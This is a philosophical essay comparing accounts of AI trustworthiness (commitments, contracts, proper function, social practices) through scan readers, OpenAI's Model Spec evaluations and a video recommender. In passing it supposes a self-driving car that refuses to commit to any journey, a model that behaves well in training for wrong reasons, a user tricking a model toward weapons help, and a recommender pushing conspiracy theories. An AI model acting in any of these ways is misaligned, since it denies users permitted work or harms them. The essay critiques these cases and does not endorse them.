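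Hawley holds that commitments can be explicit or implicit, weighty or trivial, and welcome or unwelcome. Some come with a role. *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) points out that politicians and officials have commitments beyond their pledges. A commitment is not a state of mind. Lewendon-Evans's 2020 review of *How To Be Trustworthy* gives the example of someone who accepts an invitation to a party and later can't be bothered to go. The guest is still committed after losing the intention to go, so the host may fairly be annoyed.

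Hawley uses examples of distrust to argue that trust doesn't require a good motive. We should distrust a person who lies and cheats to get ahead, even if they bear nobody ill will. An honourable campaigner who wants me imprisoned for crimes I committed bears me ill will, but I needn't distrust them, because they campaign openly and honestly. In both cases, distrust depends on whether the person keeps their commitments, and not on whether they bear ill will, as we might expect if trust were reliance on goodwill. A plumber who finishes a job as agreed only for fear of a bad review is, in this respect, as trustworthy as one who cares about the customer. The plumber's motive could still help predict whether they will keep a commitment, since a plumber who is about to retire has less to fear from reviews.

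In Hawley's view, being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments. This takes competence as well as honesty, because people can fail by promising too much. *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence* (2015) describes a terribly nice person who can't refuse a request and so misses deadlines, and another who overestimates their own skills. Both are untrustworthy, even though neither means any harm. Hawley also describes an opposite vice, over-caution, in people who will only offer to try to meet a deadline, or who avoid making commitments at all.

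Tallant objects that Hawley's definition of distrust covers too much. Hillary knows that an online shop has promised to deliver before Christmas and is sure that it will, but she buys the present from a local shop because she wants to support local business. She believes the online shop has a commitment but doesn't rely on it to fulfil it, so by Hawley's definition she distrusts it, which is plainly wrong. Tallant would instead count non-reliance as distrust only if doubts about the other party explain it, and would count someone as trusting if they believe they could rely on the other party if they needed to. This repair is sensible, and it means that a hospital that buys scan reader B because it is cheaper may still trust the maker of A. Kelsall has since proposed a commitment account that drops the requirement of reliance altogether.

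### Commitments in the design

Since a commitment is not a state of mind, a program's lack of feelings does not by itself prevent it from having commitments. But a program, like Hawley's shelf, cannot accept an invitation or make a promise. Simion and Kelp consider the possibility that a cancer-detecting program is nonetheless "committed" to finding tumours because its designers intended it to find them. Its commitments would then be whatever its design specifies, and it would be trustworthy if it worked as designed.

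They raise two objections to this idea. First, a design flaw could leave a program unable to recognise the simplest, most common kind of tumour. The program would still do everything its design specifies, so on this view it would fulfil all its commitments and be as trustworthy as a program that can recognise these tumours. But the two can't be equally trustworthy, since anything sold as a cancer detector is supposed to find common tumours. Second, if the design included an instruction that made the program crash whenever it met such a tumour, the program would fulfil a commitment by crashing.

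Hawley answers a similar problem about people, who sometimes lack a commitment they ought to have made. By taking on a role, such as parent or doctor, people commit themselves to making further commitments later. A program might likewise acquire commitments by belonging to the kind "cancer-detecting AI". Simion and Kelp reply that if an AI system's commitments come from its design, those it has because of its kind would have to come from the design of that kind, but cancer detectors in general have no design.

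Simion and Kelp's remaining objection is to Hawley's idea that one can be trustworthy by avoiding commitments. Suppose you tell a self-driving car to take you to City Hall, and it won't commit to doing so, or to anything else. The car has no unfulfilled commitments, but they think it is less trustworthy than one that commits to journeys and sometimes fails to complete them. They conclude that an AI system's obligations come from its function rather than from commitments.

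The two objections about design succeed. A design records what the designers wanted a program to do, which is different from promising anyone that the program will do it. A designer might privately aim for 99 per cent accuracy while the company promises 90, or aim for much less than the company promises.

### Contracts and warranted trust

Computer scientists have looked for the commitment in a statement of what a system is expected to do. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, draw on Hawley and Tallant to argue that all human trust in AI is trust that the system will uphold some contract. By a contract they mean any stated property that someone finds useful, such as accuracy, privacy or equal treatment of different groups. Nobody has to sign anything. They define the main terms as follows:

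- An AI model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of maintaining the contract.
- A person trusts the model to a contract if they perceive it as trustworthy to that contract and accept vulnerability to what it does.

A person who sees no risk therefore doesn't trust the model, however highly they think of it. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that an experiment doesn't measure trust if it only asks people whether they trust a model with a trivial task.

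Naming the contract makes vague claims more precise. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right half the time on a question with two possible answers, which is no better than tossing a coin. If an explanation of how the model works reveals that it is usually right about some kinds of case and usually wrong about others, people can rely on it for the cases it usually gets right, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed. The useful contract in this example specifies the kinds of case in which the model is correct. Some contracts need more work before anyone can test them. For example, a contract to be "fair" has to specify which mathematical measure of fairness it means, because there are several and no system can satisfy all of them.

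Jacovi and colleagues also distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose that a company produces an accurate model with an attractive interface. If users trust the model because of the interface, their trust is unwarranted, since they would trust an inaccurate model with the same interface just as much. They are only lucky that the model is accurate. If they trusted the model because of its accuracy, their trust would be warranted, and it would fall if the accuracy fell.

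This suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a system, make the system better or worse, and measure that trust again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted. A hospital could try this by secretly adding errors to A's answers on test scans and recording how often its radiologists still accepted the answers.

The experiment might give the wrong result for a careful radiologist, though. Suppose she trusts A because of a thorough test the hospital ran last year. Under the definition, her trust is warranted because A's accuracy produced the test results that led her to trust it. But if the hospital now adds errors to A, she has no reason to change her mind until she sees new results. The experiment would count her trust as unwarranted unless the researchers also repeated the test on the altered system and showed her the results.

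Contracts are also more vulnerable to the collapse objection than commitments are. Suppose the contract is to read at least 94 per cent of adult scans correctly. If A and B can both do this, both are trustworthy to the contract, even if neither maker knows about the contract. Being trustworthy in this sense is just being reliable at a stated task. Jacovi and colleagues chose the word "contract" partly because it implies that the developer is obliged to uphold it, which mere reliability does not. However, they treat trust based on the developer as trust between people and leave it out of their account of trust in AI, so the account omits the party that could have the obligation.

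*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) collects a system's contracts into a "trustworthiness profile". A profile might require a system to maintain accuracy above 90 per cent, to keep false positives at or below 7.5 per cent for every demographic group, and to be available 99.9 per cent of the time in any 30-day period. Ferrario also proposes a function that measures how well a system upholds its profile at a given time. In an example where accuracy is the only contract, a system scores 1 if its accuracy is at least 90 per cent, 0.5 if it is between 70 and 90 per cent, and 0 if it is lower. Systems with 89.9 and 70 per cent accuracy therefore get the same score, although the second makes about three times as many errors, so the hospital would do better to look at the contracts and measurements themselves.

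Developers regularly retrain AI systems on new data, and Ferrario mainly aims to establish when an updated system is still the same system. Ferrario proposes that it is if it performs the same technical function, has to meet the same contracts and meets them to a compatible degree. This is useful for a hospital whose supplier has promised something about A. The hospital can reasonably expect the promise to cover a retrained version that keeps the profile. If the supplier quietly removes the limit on false positives, the hospital can treat the result as a different product and decide again whether to use it.

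### Commitments made by the maker

Many of these problems disappear if the commitment belongs to the company that makes the system. A company that sells a program as a cancer detector has implicitly committed to supplying something that finds common tumours, whatever its engineers wrote in the design. If the program can't recognise those tumours, or crashes when shown one, the company has broken that commitment. Simion and Kelp were right that there is no design for cancer detectors in general, but this reply doesn't need one, because the commitment comes from what the company told its customers it was selling.

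The self-driving car is a harder case for this reply, because a company could sell the car with a notice that it promises nothing. On Hawley's account, such a company could be perfectly trustworthy, since it has no commitment to break. Hawley would presumably call it over-cautious, and its car would be of little use to anyone who had to be at City Hall by noon. That seems a fair criticism, but an evaluator who only counted broken commitments would miss it and rate this company best. Rewarding companies for the number of promises they make would encourage them to promise more than they can deliver. The evaluator needs to record what a company has committed itself to, whether it had good grounds for thinking it could deliver, and whether it did.

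A patient may rely on a commitment that the maker made to someone else, such as the hospital, and trust the maker to keep it. Hawley discusses a similar case, in which a daughter's friend has promised her a lift home from a party. Her parent has a few glasses of wine and can no longer drive. The friend promised the parent nothing, but the parent trusts the friend to keep the promise to the daughter.

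Hawley might have resisted this move, since she argued in 2017 that the distinction between trust and reliance does not apply to groups. According to *Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023), she held that organisations do not choose their words freely as people do, because their statements result from internal procedures. She also thought that apparent anger at an organisation is really anger at its members or at wider social structures.

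Bennett replies with the example of a factory that may be polluting a town's water. Worried residents can believe the company's public statements, examine the evidence it gives the regulator, or test the waste water themselves. If they take the company at its word, they risk being misled by what it chose to say, just as they would with a person. Bennett is more sympathetic to Hawley on anger. BP's negligence led to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which killed 11 workers, but that negligence may have come from incompetence or cost-cutting rather than any attitude towards the victims. Bennett concludes that we should distinguish trust in a group from reliance on it by looking at the group's commitments and its capacity to act on them, not at people's feelings about it.

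An evaluator can apply the notion of commitment to A's maker without settling this debate, because a company can undertake to do something and then fail to do it. Hawley's doubts are about whether trust is the right attitude to take to companies, and a company can break a warranty even if nobody trusted it.

### Published descriptions of behaviour

A scan reader has one task, so its maker can state an error rate. This is harder for developers of general-purpose models, which people use for almost anything. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, a long description of how it wants its models to behave. Most of it is instructions to the model. Some are rules that no user can override, such as those against causing serious harm, and others are defaults that users can change, for instance by asking for a different tone.

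A developer can tell a model how to behave without promising the public that it will. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI writes that the Spec is "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today". The Spec usually describes behaviour that OpenAI hopes to achieve within about three months. OpenAI therefore resembles Hawley's over-cautious person, who offers only to try to meet the deadline. But it has a reasonable excuse. It explains that training can't cover every situation, and that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. If OpenAI promised perfect behaviour, it would be making a commitment it knew it could not fulfil.

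Other parts of the Spec do contain commitments by OpenAI. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) writes that it is "committed to upholding" certain principles, including that its models should never be used to facilitate the creation of biological weapons. In 2026 it described two more promises as public commitments. One is that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages (instructions that it adds to a conversation) to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. The other is its intention to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. OpenAI could break either commitment. For example, secretly telling ChatGPT to favour one political party would break the first, even if the model ignored the instruction.

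However, it might be hard for anyone outside the company to find out about a breach. As OpenAI acknowledges, these commitments go beyond what people can measure in a model's behaviour, because they also concern the company's intentions in training and how it deploys its models. Internal documents or the findings of an inspector with access to the company would be better evidence of a breach than conversations with ChatGPT.

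People also need to be able to agree on what would count as a breach. The principle about weapons leaves unclear whether OpenAI breaks its commitment whenever a determined user tricks a model into helping with a weapon, or only if OpenAI's precautions were inadequate. OpenAI and a victim could sincerely disagree. For the model's everyday behaviour, OpenAI aims to write rules precise enough that two readers would agree whether an answer follows them, and it has tried to measure how often its models comply. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of 596 test conversations covering 225 points in the Spec. In one, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku and a user asks for three, so the model complies with the Spec if it writes one.

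OpenAI's own GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and Guo and Wolfe counted an answer as compliant if the median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o, one of the older models, complied in 72 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. GPT-5 Thinking, which graded its own answers, scored highest, with 89 per cent. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, since the test weights a trivial lapse of style the same as a dangerous answer and doesn't reflect how often each situation occurs in real use. It also leaves out images, tasks in which the model acts on its own, and attempts to trick the model.

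OpenAI had not promised full compliance, so the 13 per cent of cases in which GPT-5.4 Thinking did not comply were not broken promises. But OpenAI could use a test like this to make a promise, for example that every new model will comply in at least 85 per cent of cases, and in all cases involving certain serious harms. Other people could then repeat the test to check whether OpenAI had kept it.

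A commitment also has to remain in place when keeping it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI calls the Spec a "living document", and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list revisions in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. Among other changes, the August revision added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. A company can revise its commitments for the future, as companies often do with their terms. But when training teaches a model to behave in a way that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug, which it may fix by changing either the model or the Spec. That is a sensible way to maintain a description of intended behaviour, but people can't make up for breaking a promise by rewording it. If the Spec's rules were commitments, OpenAI would have to judge a model's behaviour by the version in force when it occurred, even if it later revised the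 Spec.

The same tests apply to the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. A statement about how Claude should behave would become a commitment only if Anthropic undertook to make Claude behave that way to some stated degree. A statement about what Anthropic itself will do could be a commitment as it stands.

### A stated error rate

Suppose A's maker publicly takes responsibility for A's readings of adults' scans from four named makes of scanner, and promises that A will misread no more than 60 of every 1,000 such scans in a yearly audit. B's maker publishes only B's score of 950 out of 1,000.

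If A's true error rate is 5 per cent, its maker will break this promise in about one audit in 15, because some samples contain more difficult scans than others. If it had promised no more than 50 errors, it would break the promise in nearly half of all audits, and if it had promised no more than 70, in only about one in 400. The maker also has to know the true error rate. If its only evidence is the hospital's test, the true rate could easily be 6.5 per cent, and A would then make more than 60 errors in about seven audits out of ten. Hawley thinks a trustworthy party needs this kind of competence. A maker that chose the number 60 because it sounded impressive would be untrustworthy even if it sincerely hoped to keep its promise.

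Suppose that next year's audit finds that each reader made 80 errors. The hospital learns that both readers are worse than it thought. It also has a complaint against A's maker, which said this would not happen, and can ask for an explanation, a repair or its money back. It has no such complaint against B's maker, which only reported a past score. B's maker never said how many errors were too many, but it did sell B as a tumour detector, so it would be at fault if B missed most tumours, whatever the law also requires of it.

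The hospital can also see from the statement where A's maker has made no promise about accuracy. If it wants to use A on children or with a fifth make of scanner, it knows to run its own tests or ask the maker to extend the commitment. B's maker did not specify which patients and scanners B's score applies to, so the hospital has to guess.

Two equally accurate readers can therefore differ in commitment, even if neither has goodwill. The hospital can look for evidence of commitment in published statements, audits and the maker's record of keeping its word. But commitment belongs to the reader together with its maker. If another company sold the same code as A without the statement, the hospital would have less to hold that company to, although the code's readings of the scans would be the same.

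A commitment is also only one consideration. If B misread 30 scans in 1,000 and A misread 50, most hospitals should probably choose B, because the promise about A would not prevent its 20 extra errors. Before choosing, the hospital could ask B's maker for a statement like the one about A. A refusal would be hard to interpret, since the maker might be over-cautious or might know something about B's errors that the hospital does not.

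## Proper function and the obligations it creates

A scan reader seems to have an obligation to find tumours, even if nobody has promised that it will, because that is what scan readers are for. Simion and Kelp build their account of trustworthiness on this idea. They hold that being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations. In their view, people acquire obligations in many ways, including by making promises, but AI systems acquire them from their functions, not from commitments. If this is right, the hospital can ask whether a reader does what it should without first finding a promise or a party with goodwill.

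Kelp and Simion (2024) use the human heart as their model in *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to four commentators. They explain that the heart's function is to pump blood, so there are facts about how it should work. It should beat at a certain rate, and when it does so while properly connected to arteries and veins, it should pump blood. A heart that beats too slowly is malfunctioning, even though it has no mind and has made no promise.

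### Design functions and etiological functions

An artefact's design function is what its designer intended it to do. It has this function even if it never succeeds, as with many failed inventions. An artefact has the etiological function of doing something if earlier artefacts of its kind did it, people benefited, and the benefit helps explain why the kind still exists ("etiological" means concerned with causes). Cutting is a kitchen knife's function in both senses. Its designer meant it to cut, and people still make knives because earlier ones were useful for cutting.

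Design functions and etiological functions each come with norms for working properly, and the two sets of norms usually agree. Where they conflict, Simion and Kelp let the etiological norms override the design norms, because what matters most about an artefact with a function is that it fulfils it reliably. They add that designers tend to adopt whatever proves more reliable. This fairly describes how products improve, but it doesn't show why the more reliable standard should bind a product whose designer ignored it.

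The override applies to the cancer-detecting program that misses common tumours because of its design. The program meets its design norms, but programs of this kind persist partly because they recognise tumours, and this one cannot recognise the tumours doctors see most often. It is therefore malfunctioning as a cancer detector and is less trustworthy than an ordinary one.

This verdict depends on which kind the program belongs to. A blunt knife, for example, is a bad knife but may be a perfect stage prop. Similarly, the program's maker could say that it is really a detector of rare tumours, and works very well as one. Simion and Kelp do not say how to settle such a dispute. The obvious evidence is what the maker told its customers they were buying. But if we use that evidence, the program's function depends partly on the sort of implicit undertaking that Simion and Kelp's account was supposed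 to replace.

### Degrees and thresholds

Simion and Kelp define an AI system as maximally trustworthy with regard to a task if it is as strongly disposed as possible to meet the obligations its functions create to do that task. The closer a system comes to this maximum, the more trustworthy it is. Calling a system simply "trustworthy" means that it comes close enough, on all the relevant tasks, to pass a threshold that depends on the conversation.

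The conversation sets the threshold by first selecting the relevant tasks and then determining how strong the disposition to do them has to be. If someone calls George a trustworthy babysitter, the tasks include watching and feeding the children. If someone calls Ann a trustworthy physician, the tasks include diagnosing illnesses and prescribing medicine, but her patients and the hospital's stakeholders may have different tasks in mind. More than one set of tasks may qualify, so two physicians can both be trustworthy because of different strengths.

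The same scan reader could therefore be trustworthy in one conversation and not in another. Radiologists and managers might both expect A to find tumours, but radiologists might also need it to flag doubtful scans, while managers might need it to get through the day's scans by six o'clock. If A flags well but runs slowly, the radiologists can call it trustworthy and the managers can deny it, and both will be right. This is probably how people use the word, but it means that the hospital would learn very little from a certificate calling A "trustworthy" unless the certificate also specified the tasks and the threshold.

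### Why lists of requirements should vary

Simion and Kelp can offer the explanation that Purves and colleagues found missing from lists of criteria for trustworthy AI. On their account, a property belongs on the list for a system if having it is part of being disposed to meet the obligations that the system's functions create, so the list should vary with the function. For example, if hospitals keep cancer detection programs because they help patients without harming them, such a program has to be safe.

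Simion and Kelp illustrate this with explainability. They think a program that scores people's creditworthiness plausibly has an obligation to be explainable, since people refused a mortgage need to know why to improve their score. A diagnostic program need not explain much of how it works to patients, because explanations are meant to produce understanding, and in complicated cases patients would understand little however much they were told.

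This is more informative than a list, because it gives a reason for leaving an item out as well as for including it. However, the credit example does not follow easily from the account. Lenders use scoring programs because they predict who will fail to repay, and this could keep them in use even if no applicant ever received an explanation. If a law required lenders to give reasons, programs that could not supply them might disappear, and explainability would then help explain why the others persisted. But applicants need the reasons just as much without such a law. The diagnostic example also leaves out doctors, who can understand more than patients and may need an explanation to catch the program's mistakes.

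### A knife, a chatbot and a recommender

The account works best for a simple tool such as a knife. A knife that performs its function well benefits the person who relies on it. Its function is easy to identify, and anyone can test whether the knife fulfils it.

A new general-purpose language model has no such obvious function. Some people who build these models say the models only predict the next token, a word or part of a word. If that were their function, a model that fluently continued a false statement would be working properly. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, reply that functions can change. Their example is Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. It became a toy after children started playing with it and the manufacturer sold it and developed it for that use, adding colours and moulds. They contrast it with WD-40, which was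 made to displace water from machine parts. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that the company has changed the basic product to make it lubricate better, so Grzankowski and colleagues say it is still just a water displacer.

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to answer questions, give advice and make jokes. On one view, these later tasks become part of what the model is for, so an evaluator can identify its functions by asking what its developer trained it to do after the initial stage.

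Simion and Kelp's definition seems to give a different result for WD-40. If people keep buying it because it lubricates, lubrication helps to explain why it persists, whether or not the formula has changed. The difference matters for chatbots because many people might ask one about their symptoms even though its developer never trained it to give medical advice. Giving such advice would not be one of its functions under Grzankowski and colleagues' test, but under Simion and Kelp's it would become one once it helped to explain why people kept subscribing. Simion and Kelp's result seems better, since a developer could otherwise profit from a dangerous use and avoid any standard for it by not trying to improve the model.

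But a history takes time to build up. A new model may inherit functions from earlier chatbots, but the first chatbot had none to inherit, so only its designers' intentions could set a standard for it. "Answering whatever people ask" is also too general a function to evaluate a model against. It makes sense to ask separately whether the model is a trustworthy translator, tax adviser or programmer, as one asks whether George is a trustworthy babysitter. These separate questions don't cover tasks that nobody has yet thought of giving the model.

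In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Choi imagines a future general system that acquires new functions by interacting with its surroundings. Since these functions come from neither its design nor its history, the system has no obligation to fulfil them. Choi argues that if they benefit people in need, fulfilling them goes beyond duty and should make the system more trustworthy, which Simion and Kelp's account cannot allow. An assistant that learned by itself to warn users about fraud might be an example.

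Kelp and Simion reply with a choice between two nurseries that are alike except that one gives the children a sticker every week. The sticker may be a reason to prefer that nursery, but it does not make the nursery more trustworthy. If one nursery instead served more fruit, it might be more trustworthy, but only because moral and social norms already require nurseries to feed children well. This reply works for nurseries but helps less with the assistant, because Kelp and Simion derive an AI system's obligations from its functions alone, and so cannot appeal to moral and social norms to explain why the warnings count. They would have to say that the warnings, like the sticker, may be a reason to prefer the assistant but do not make it more trustworthy. The hospital could accept that answer. If A also turned out to detect broken ribs, the hospital could record how reliably it did so without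 deciding whether this made it a more trustworthy tumour detector.

YouTube's recommender, the program that suggests what to watch next, has caused Simion and Kelp the most trouble. Its makers optimise it to keep people watching, which brings in advertising money. Keeping people watching is therefore its design function, and also its etiological function if success at this explains why such programs persist. If it succeeded partly by recommending conspiracy theories, it would still meet all its functional obligations, so the account seems to imply that it is highly trustworthy. J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup, two of the commentators, object to this result.

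Carter considers limiting the account to programs whose function is to represent the world accurately, such as cancer detectors. That would exclude the recommender, but it would also exclude AlphaCode, whose function is to write useful computer code. Carter thinks AlphaCode should at least be able to qualify.

Kelp and Simion agree that this limit would exclude too much, and mostly accept the original result. They say the recommender is trustworthy at keeping people watching, but not at preventing conspiracy theories, which is not its function. They compare it to a gang member who promptly carries out a killing when the boss orders one. The killing is abhorrent, but it counts towards being a trustworthy gang member. Moral norms bear on whether we should use or modify the recommender, but not on how trustworthy it is.

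The comparison is consistent, but it also shows the standard's weakness. The boss can trust the gang member, but the victim cannot. Similarly, the company can trust the recommender to keep a teenager watching, but the teenager's parents have no reason to welcome this. A hospital that learns a system fulfils its function still needs to ask who benefits from that function.

One repair is to count only benefits to the people who rely on a system. The recommender's function would then be to find videos that viewers are glad to have watched. Ferrario describes other theories of function that could give different results. If users' goals determine an artefact's function, the recommender is for finding good videos. If an artefact's function is its role in a larger system, like a spam filter's role in an email system, the recommender may be for selling advertisements. These theories would help the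 parents only if the parents had a reason to choose one over another. The etiological theory was attractive because it seemed to base a thing's function on facts about why the thing exists, but those facts may well favour selling advertisements.

Nyrup (2023), in a commentary also called *Trustworthy AI*, adds that on this account a system can count as more trustworthy because its designers intended less for it. The designers of one recommender might want it to hold people's attention without dividing them politically, while the designers of another want it only to hold their attention. If the first recommender reduces division slightly, but less than its designers intended, it fails at one of its functions. The second fails at none, so it seems more trustworthy, although it does more harm.

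A scan reader can raise the same problem without anyone intending harm. Suppose 5 per cent of a hospital's patients belong to a group that was rare in the training data, and a reader is right on 76 per cent of their scans and 96 per cent of everyone else's. Its overall accuracy is 95 per cent (0.05 × 76 + 0.95 × 96). If hospitals have always bought readers for their overall accuracy, that accuracy explains why readers persist, and this one is functioning properly. Nyrup makes this point about credit scoring, where a lender loses little from errors about a small group.

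### Whether functional norms are obligations

Choi also doubts that functions create obligations. Suppose that a bioengineer creates a human being to navigate vehicles, with a mind set on doing so, and that she survives because she is good at it. She still has no obligation to navigate. If these facts do not oblige her, it is hard to see why similar facts should oblige a satnav.

Choi looks for something that could turn a function into an obligation. If a satnav in some sense wants to navigate well, it may be rational for it to do so, but that doesn't make it obligatory. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics require robots to protect their own existence, which could oblige a satnav to work well if its survival depended on it, but some systems survive however badly they work. One could also say that a system is virtuous because it fulfils its function, but Simion and Kelp cannot, since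 they avoid relying on the idea that machines have virtues.

Kelp and Simion reply that the obligation is conditional. It ought to be the case that a thing fulfils its function when it is functioning normally in normal conditions. A satnav that nobody installs, or one in a car that nobody drives, therefore violates no obligation. This makes the norm more plausible but does not answer Choi's objection. Even if the engineered navigator were healthy, awake and sitting in a car with a map, she would be free to refuse.

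"Ought" can express a standard or an obligation owed to someone. A doctor who says that a heart ought to beat faster is judging it by the standard for hearts, not saying that it owes anyone a heartbeat. Navigators also have a standard, but the engineered woman has a life of her own and can choose whether to be a navigator. A satnav has no such life, so nothing competes with the standard, but the satnav still owes no one anything. If it fails to meet the standard, its owner has a reason to repair or replace it, and any complaint has to go to a person or a company.

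Simion and Kelp can therefore still judge the tumour program defective, since that only requires a standard. But they use obligations to distinguish trustworthiness from reliability. They hold that someone who buys coffee at the same shop every morning is a reliable customer but not a trustworthy one, because nobody is obliged to buy coffee. If AI systems have only standards and no obligations, Simion and Kelp cannot distinguish trustworthy systems from reliable ones in this way.

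Fei Song, another commentator, objects that the account implies AI systems can betray us. Kelp and Simion are not sure that this is absurd, since norms about how a system should work entitle us to do more than predict what it will do. They also note that people say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's dilapidated one. As with Tallant's ladder, this is evidence about how people use the word "trust", and it cannot settle whether a car has any obligations to them.

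Song prefers to keep requiring goodwill, but of a network of people and machines. On this proposal, we can and should trust the network if the members capable of goodwill are trustworthy and the rest are reliable. Kelp and Simion reply that a network can treat a group unjustly even if every part of it meets this condition. They seem to be right. A hospital with kind staff and a machine that reads scans accurately might offer scans only on weekday mornings, which delays diagnosis for people who cannot take time off work. Examining the staff and the machine separately would not reveal this fault.

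### What remains if the account collapses

The collapse objection applies easily to this account. Simion and Kelp do not say how to measure a system's distance from maximal trustworthiness. The natural measure is how often the system would fulfil its function in normal conditions, which is just its reliability. A and B belong to the same kind and are equally accurate, so the hospital would rate them equally trustworthy.

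The account gives a reason for choosing one description of the task over another. If the maker of the tumour program tests it only on rare tumours and reports 99 per cent accuracy, the program is reliable at the task the maker has stated. The hospital can object that this is the wrong task, because hospitals have kept such programs for finding tumours in general. An evaluator who relied on the maker's specification could not make this objection.

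A defender could also point out that Simion and Kelp's norms concern how a thing works, as well as what it achieves. A thing functions properly when it works in a way that reliably leads to success in normal conditions. In the earlier version of the two readers example, A detects tumours, while B detects something that accompanies tumours in images from the current scanner. If normal conditions include only that scanner, B's way of working is reliable and B is functioning properly. But if hospitals adopted scan readers because the programs worked on many makes of scanner, normal conditions include all of those makes. B is then already malfunctioning, even though the hospital hasn't yet bought a new scanner and B has made no extra errors.

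This result is attractive because it identifies B's fault early. The evidence would be tests on other scanners and records of why hospitals kept some earlier readers and dropped others. But the critic can still describe the fault as low reliability across the scanners in common use. The history also gives no guidance about a type of scanner nobody has used before, so the hospital would have to decide whether to require A and B to work on it.

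### Nyrup's alternative

Nyrup agrees that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet obligations, but holds that an AI system's obligations come from the social practices it becomes part of. Nyrup traces the problem with the recommender to Simion and Kelp's account, which suits tools like knives, whose functions usually match the interests of the people who rely on them. But makers can also give a system functions that work against the people who rely on it, who then have no reason to trust it just because it works properly. AI systems also differ from knives because they take over parts of jobs that people do, such as diagnosing illness or deciding who gets a loan, and norms already exist for how people should do those jobs.

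Nyrup follows the philosopher Sally Haslanger in treating a social practice as a pattern of learned behaviour that lets people coordinate their actions and hold one another accountable through shared meanings. For instance, telling someone that their biopsy came back positive counts as giving a diagnosis only if the right person does it in the right setting. The person giving the diagnosis then needs good evidence for it, and the patient gains access to treatment. An AI system takes part in a practice if it does something that plays the same role as one of these meaningful actions or contributes to what the people in the practice do.

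The system's obligations come from the norms that should govern its role, allowing for any changes its introduction makes to the practice. As a first approximation, these are the norms that would best help the practice achieve its overall social function. Nyrup calls this view modest anthropocentrism. The system inherits some of the obligations of a person in a similar role, but it does not need consciousness or moral responsibility to meet them.

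A diagnosis, for example, directs treatment, but it also helps patients give informed consent and plan their lives, and for that they need someone to explain what it means. A program that reads scans but cannot explain the diagnosis may still be acceptable if the doctors understand the patient's condition well enough to explain it themselves. But if the doctors come to rely on the program so much that they lose this understanding, the program acquires an obligation to provide explanations. Simion and Kelp's treatment of explainability relied on how little patients would understand of the program's workings. This account is better because patients need to know what the diagnosis means for them, and may not care how the program works.

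Two equally accurate readers can therefore differ in whether they meet Nyrup's standard, depending on where they are used. Suppose reader A explains its findings in words a patient can follow and reader B gives only a verdict. Both might meet the standard in a hospital where a radiologist studies every scan and talks to the patient, but only A might meet it in a clinic with no radiologist. To tell which situation it is in, a hospital would have to observe how its staff work with the reader and whether they can still explain a diagnosis. An evaluator could also count explanation as part of reliability, but Nyrup gives a reason to require it in the clinic and not in the hospital.

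The proposal has its own difficulty with harmful systems. Nyrup concedes that some social practices partly serve unjust ends, such as exploiting people who are already badly off, and that it would be deeply unsatisfactory to call a system trustworthy for preserving them. Social practices could instead be defined so that they have to benefit everyone or let people hold one another appropriately accountable. Kelp and Simion reply that recommending conspiracy theories for profit might then not be a social practice, in which case the recommender would get no obligations from it. They also consider the view that moral norms govern any system that takes over a human role within a practice, but object that this would impose moral norms on the machines that replaced factory workers.

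Their reply about the definition seems correct, but the objection about factory machines is weaker. A robot that replaces a welder should stop when somebody steps in front of it. The care the welder owed other workers is a natural source for this requirement, and applying it to the robot doesn't assume that the robot has a conscience. As with functions, it is clearer to call this a standard for the robot and an obligation of the factory.

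Nyrup's proposal is also harder for evaluators to apply than Simion and Kelp's. Simion and Kelp's requires historical research into why a kind of product persists, whereas Nyrup's requires a moral judgement about which norms should govern a practice, and competent evaluators with the same evidence may disagree. For a scan reader, medicine's professional codes would settle many of the norms. Recommending videos has no comparable code, so evaluators would have to work out most of the norms themselves before they could say what the recommender was doing wrong.

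## Normative expectations and delegated discretion

A robot that replaces a welder ought to stop when somebody steps in front of it. If it doesn't and the person is hurt, the factory is responsible. An expectation can therefore be about a machine while people are responsible for meeting it. The philosopher Philip Nickel bases his account of trust in medical AI on expectations of this kind.

### Predicting and holding to a standard

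A commuter on a bad railway line can predict that her train will be late and, without contradicting herself, still expect it to be on time, in the sense that she thinks it ought to be. This second expectation is normative, so she can keep it when the train is late and complain to the company. Hatherley separates trust from reliance in the same way, in a sentence that Durán and Pozzi quote: we rely on people when we predict what they will do, and trust them when we judge what they ought to do.

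The moral philosopher Margaret Urban Walker explains the purpose of such complaints in her book *Moral Repair*. According to Wilburn's (2007) review of the same name, Walker allows that people talk of trusting a bridge, but thinks that trusting a person also involves expecting them to behave as they should. People feel resentment when somebody breaks a norm they were counting on, and by resenting it they call on the wrongdoer and the community to reaffirm the norm. Repairing the fault is therefore only part of answering the complaint. Suppose the maker of scan reader A discovers that A misses tumours near the edge of an image, and quietly corrects this in the next version. The hospital can now predict better results, but nobody has acknowledged that A should have found those tumours.

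Normative expectations can also be mistaken. Durán and Pozzi cite Nickel's earlier work on doctors who prescribe antibiotics for a cold because they fear breaching their patients' trust. The patients' expectation is mistaken, so a doctor who refuses has not let them down. Similarly, a hospital has no grounds for complaint if a program sold only for finding tumours overlooks a broken rib.

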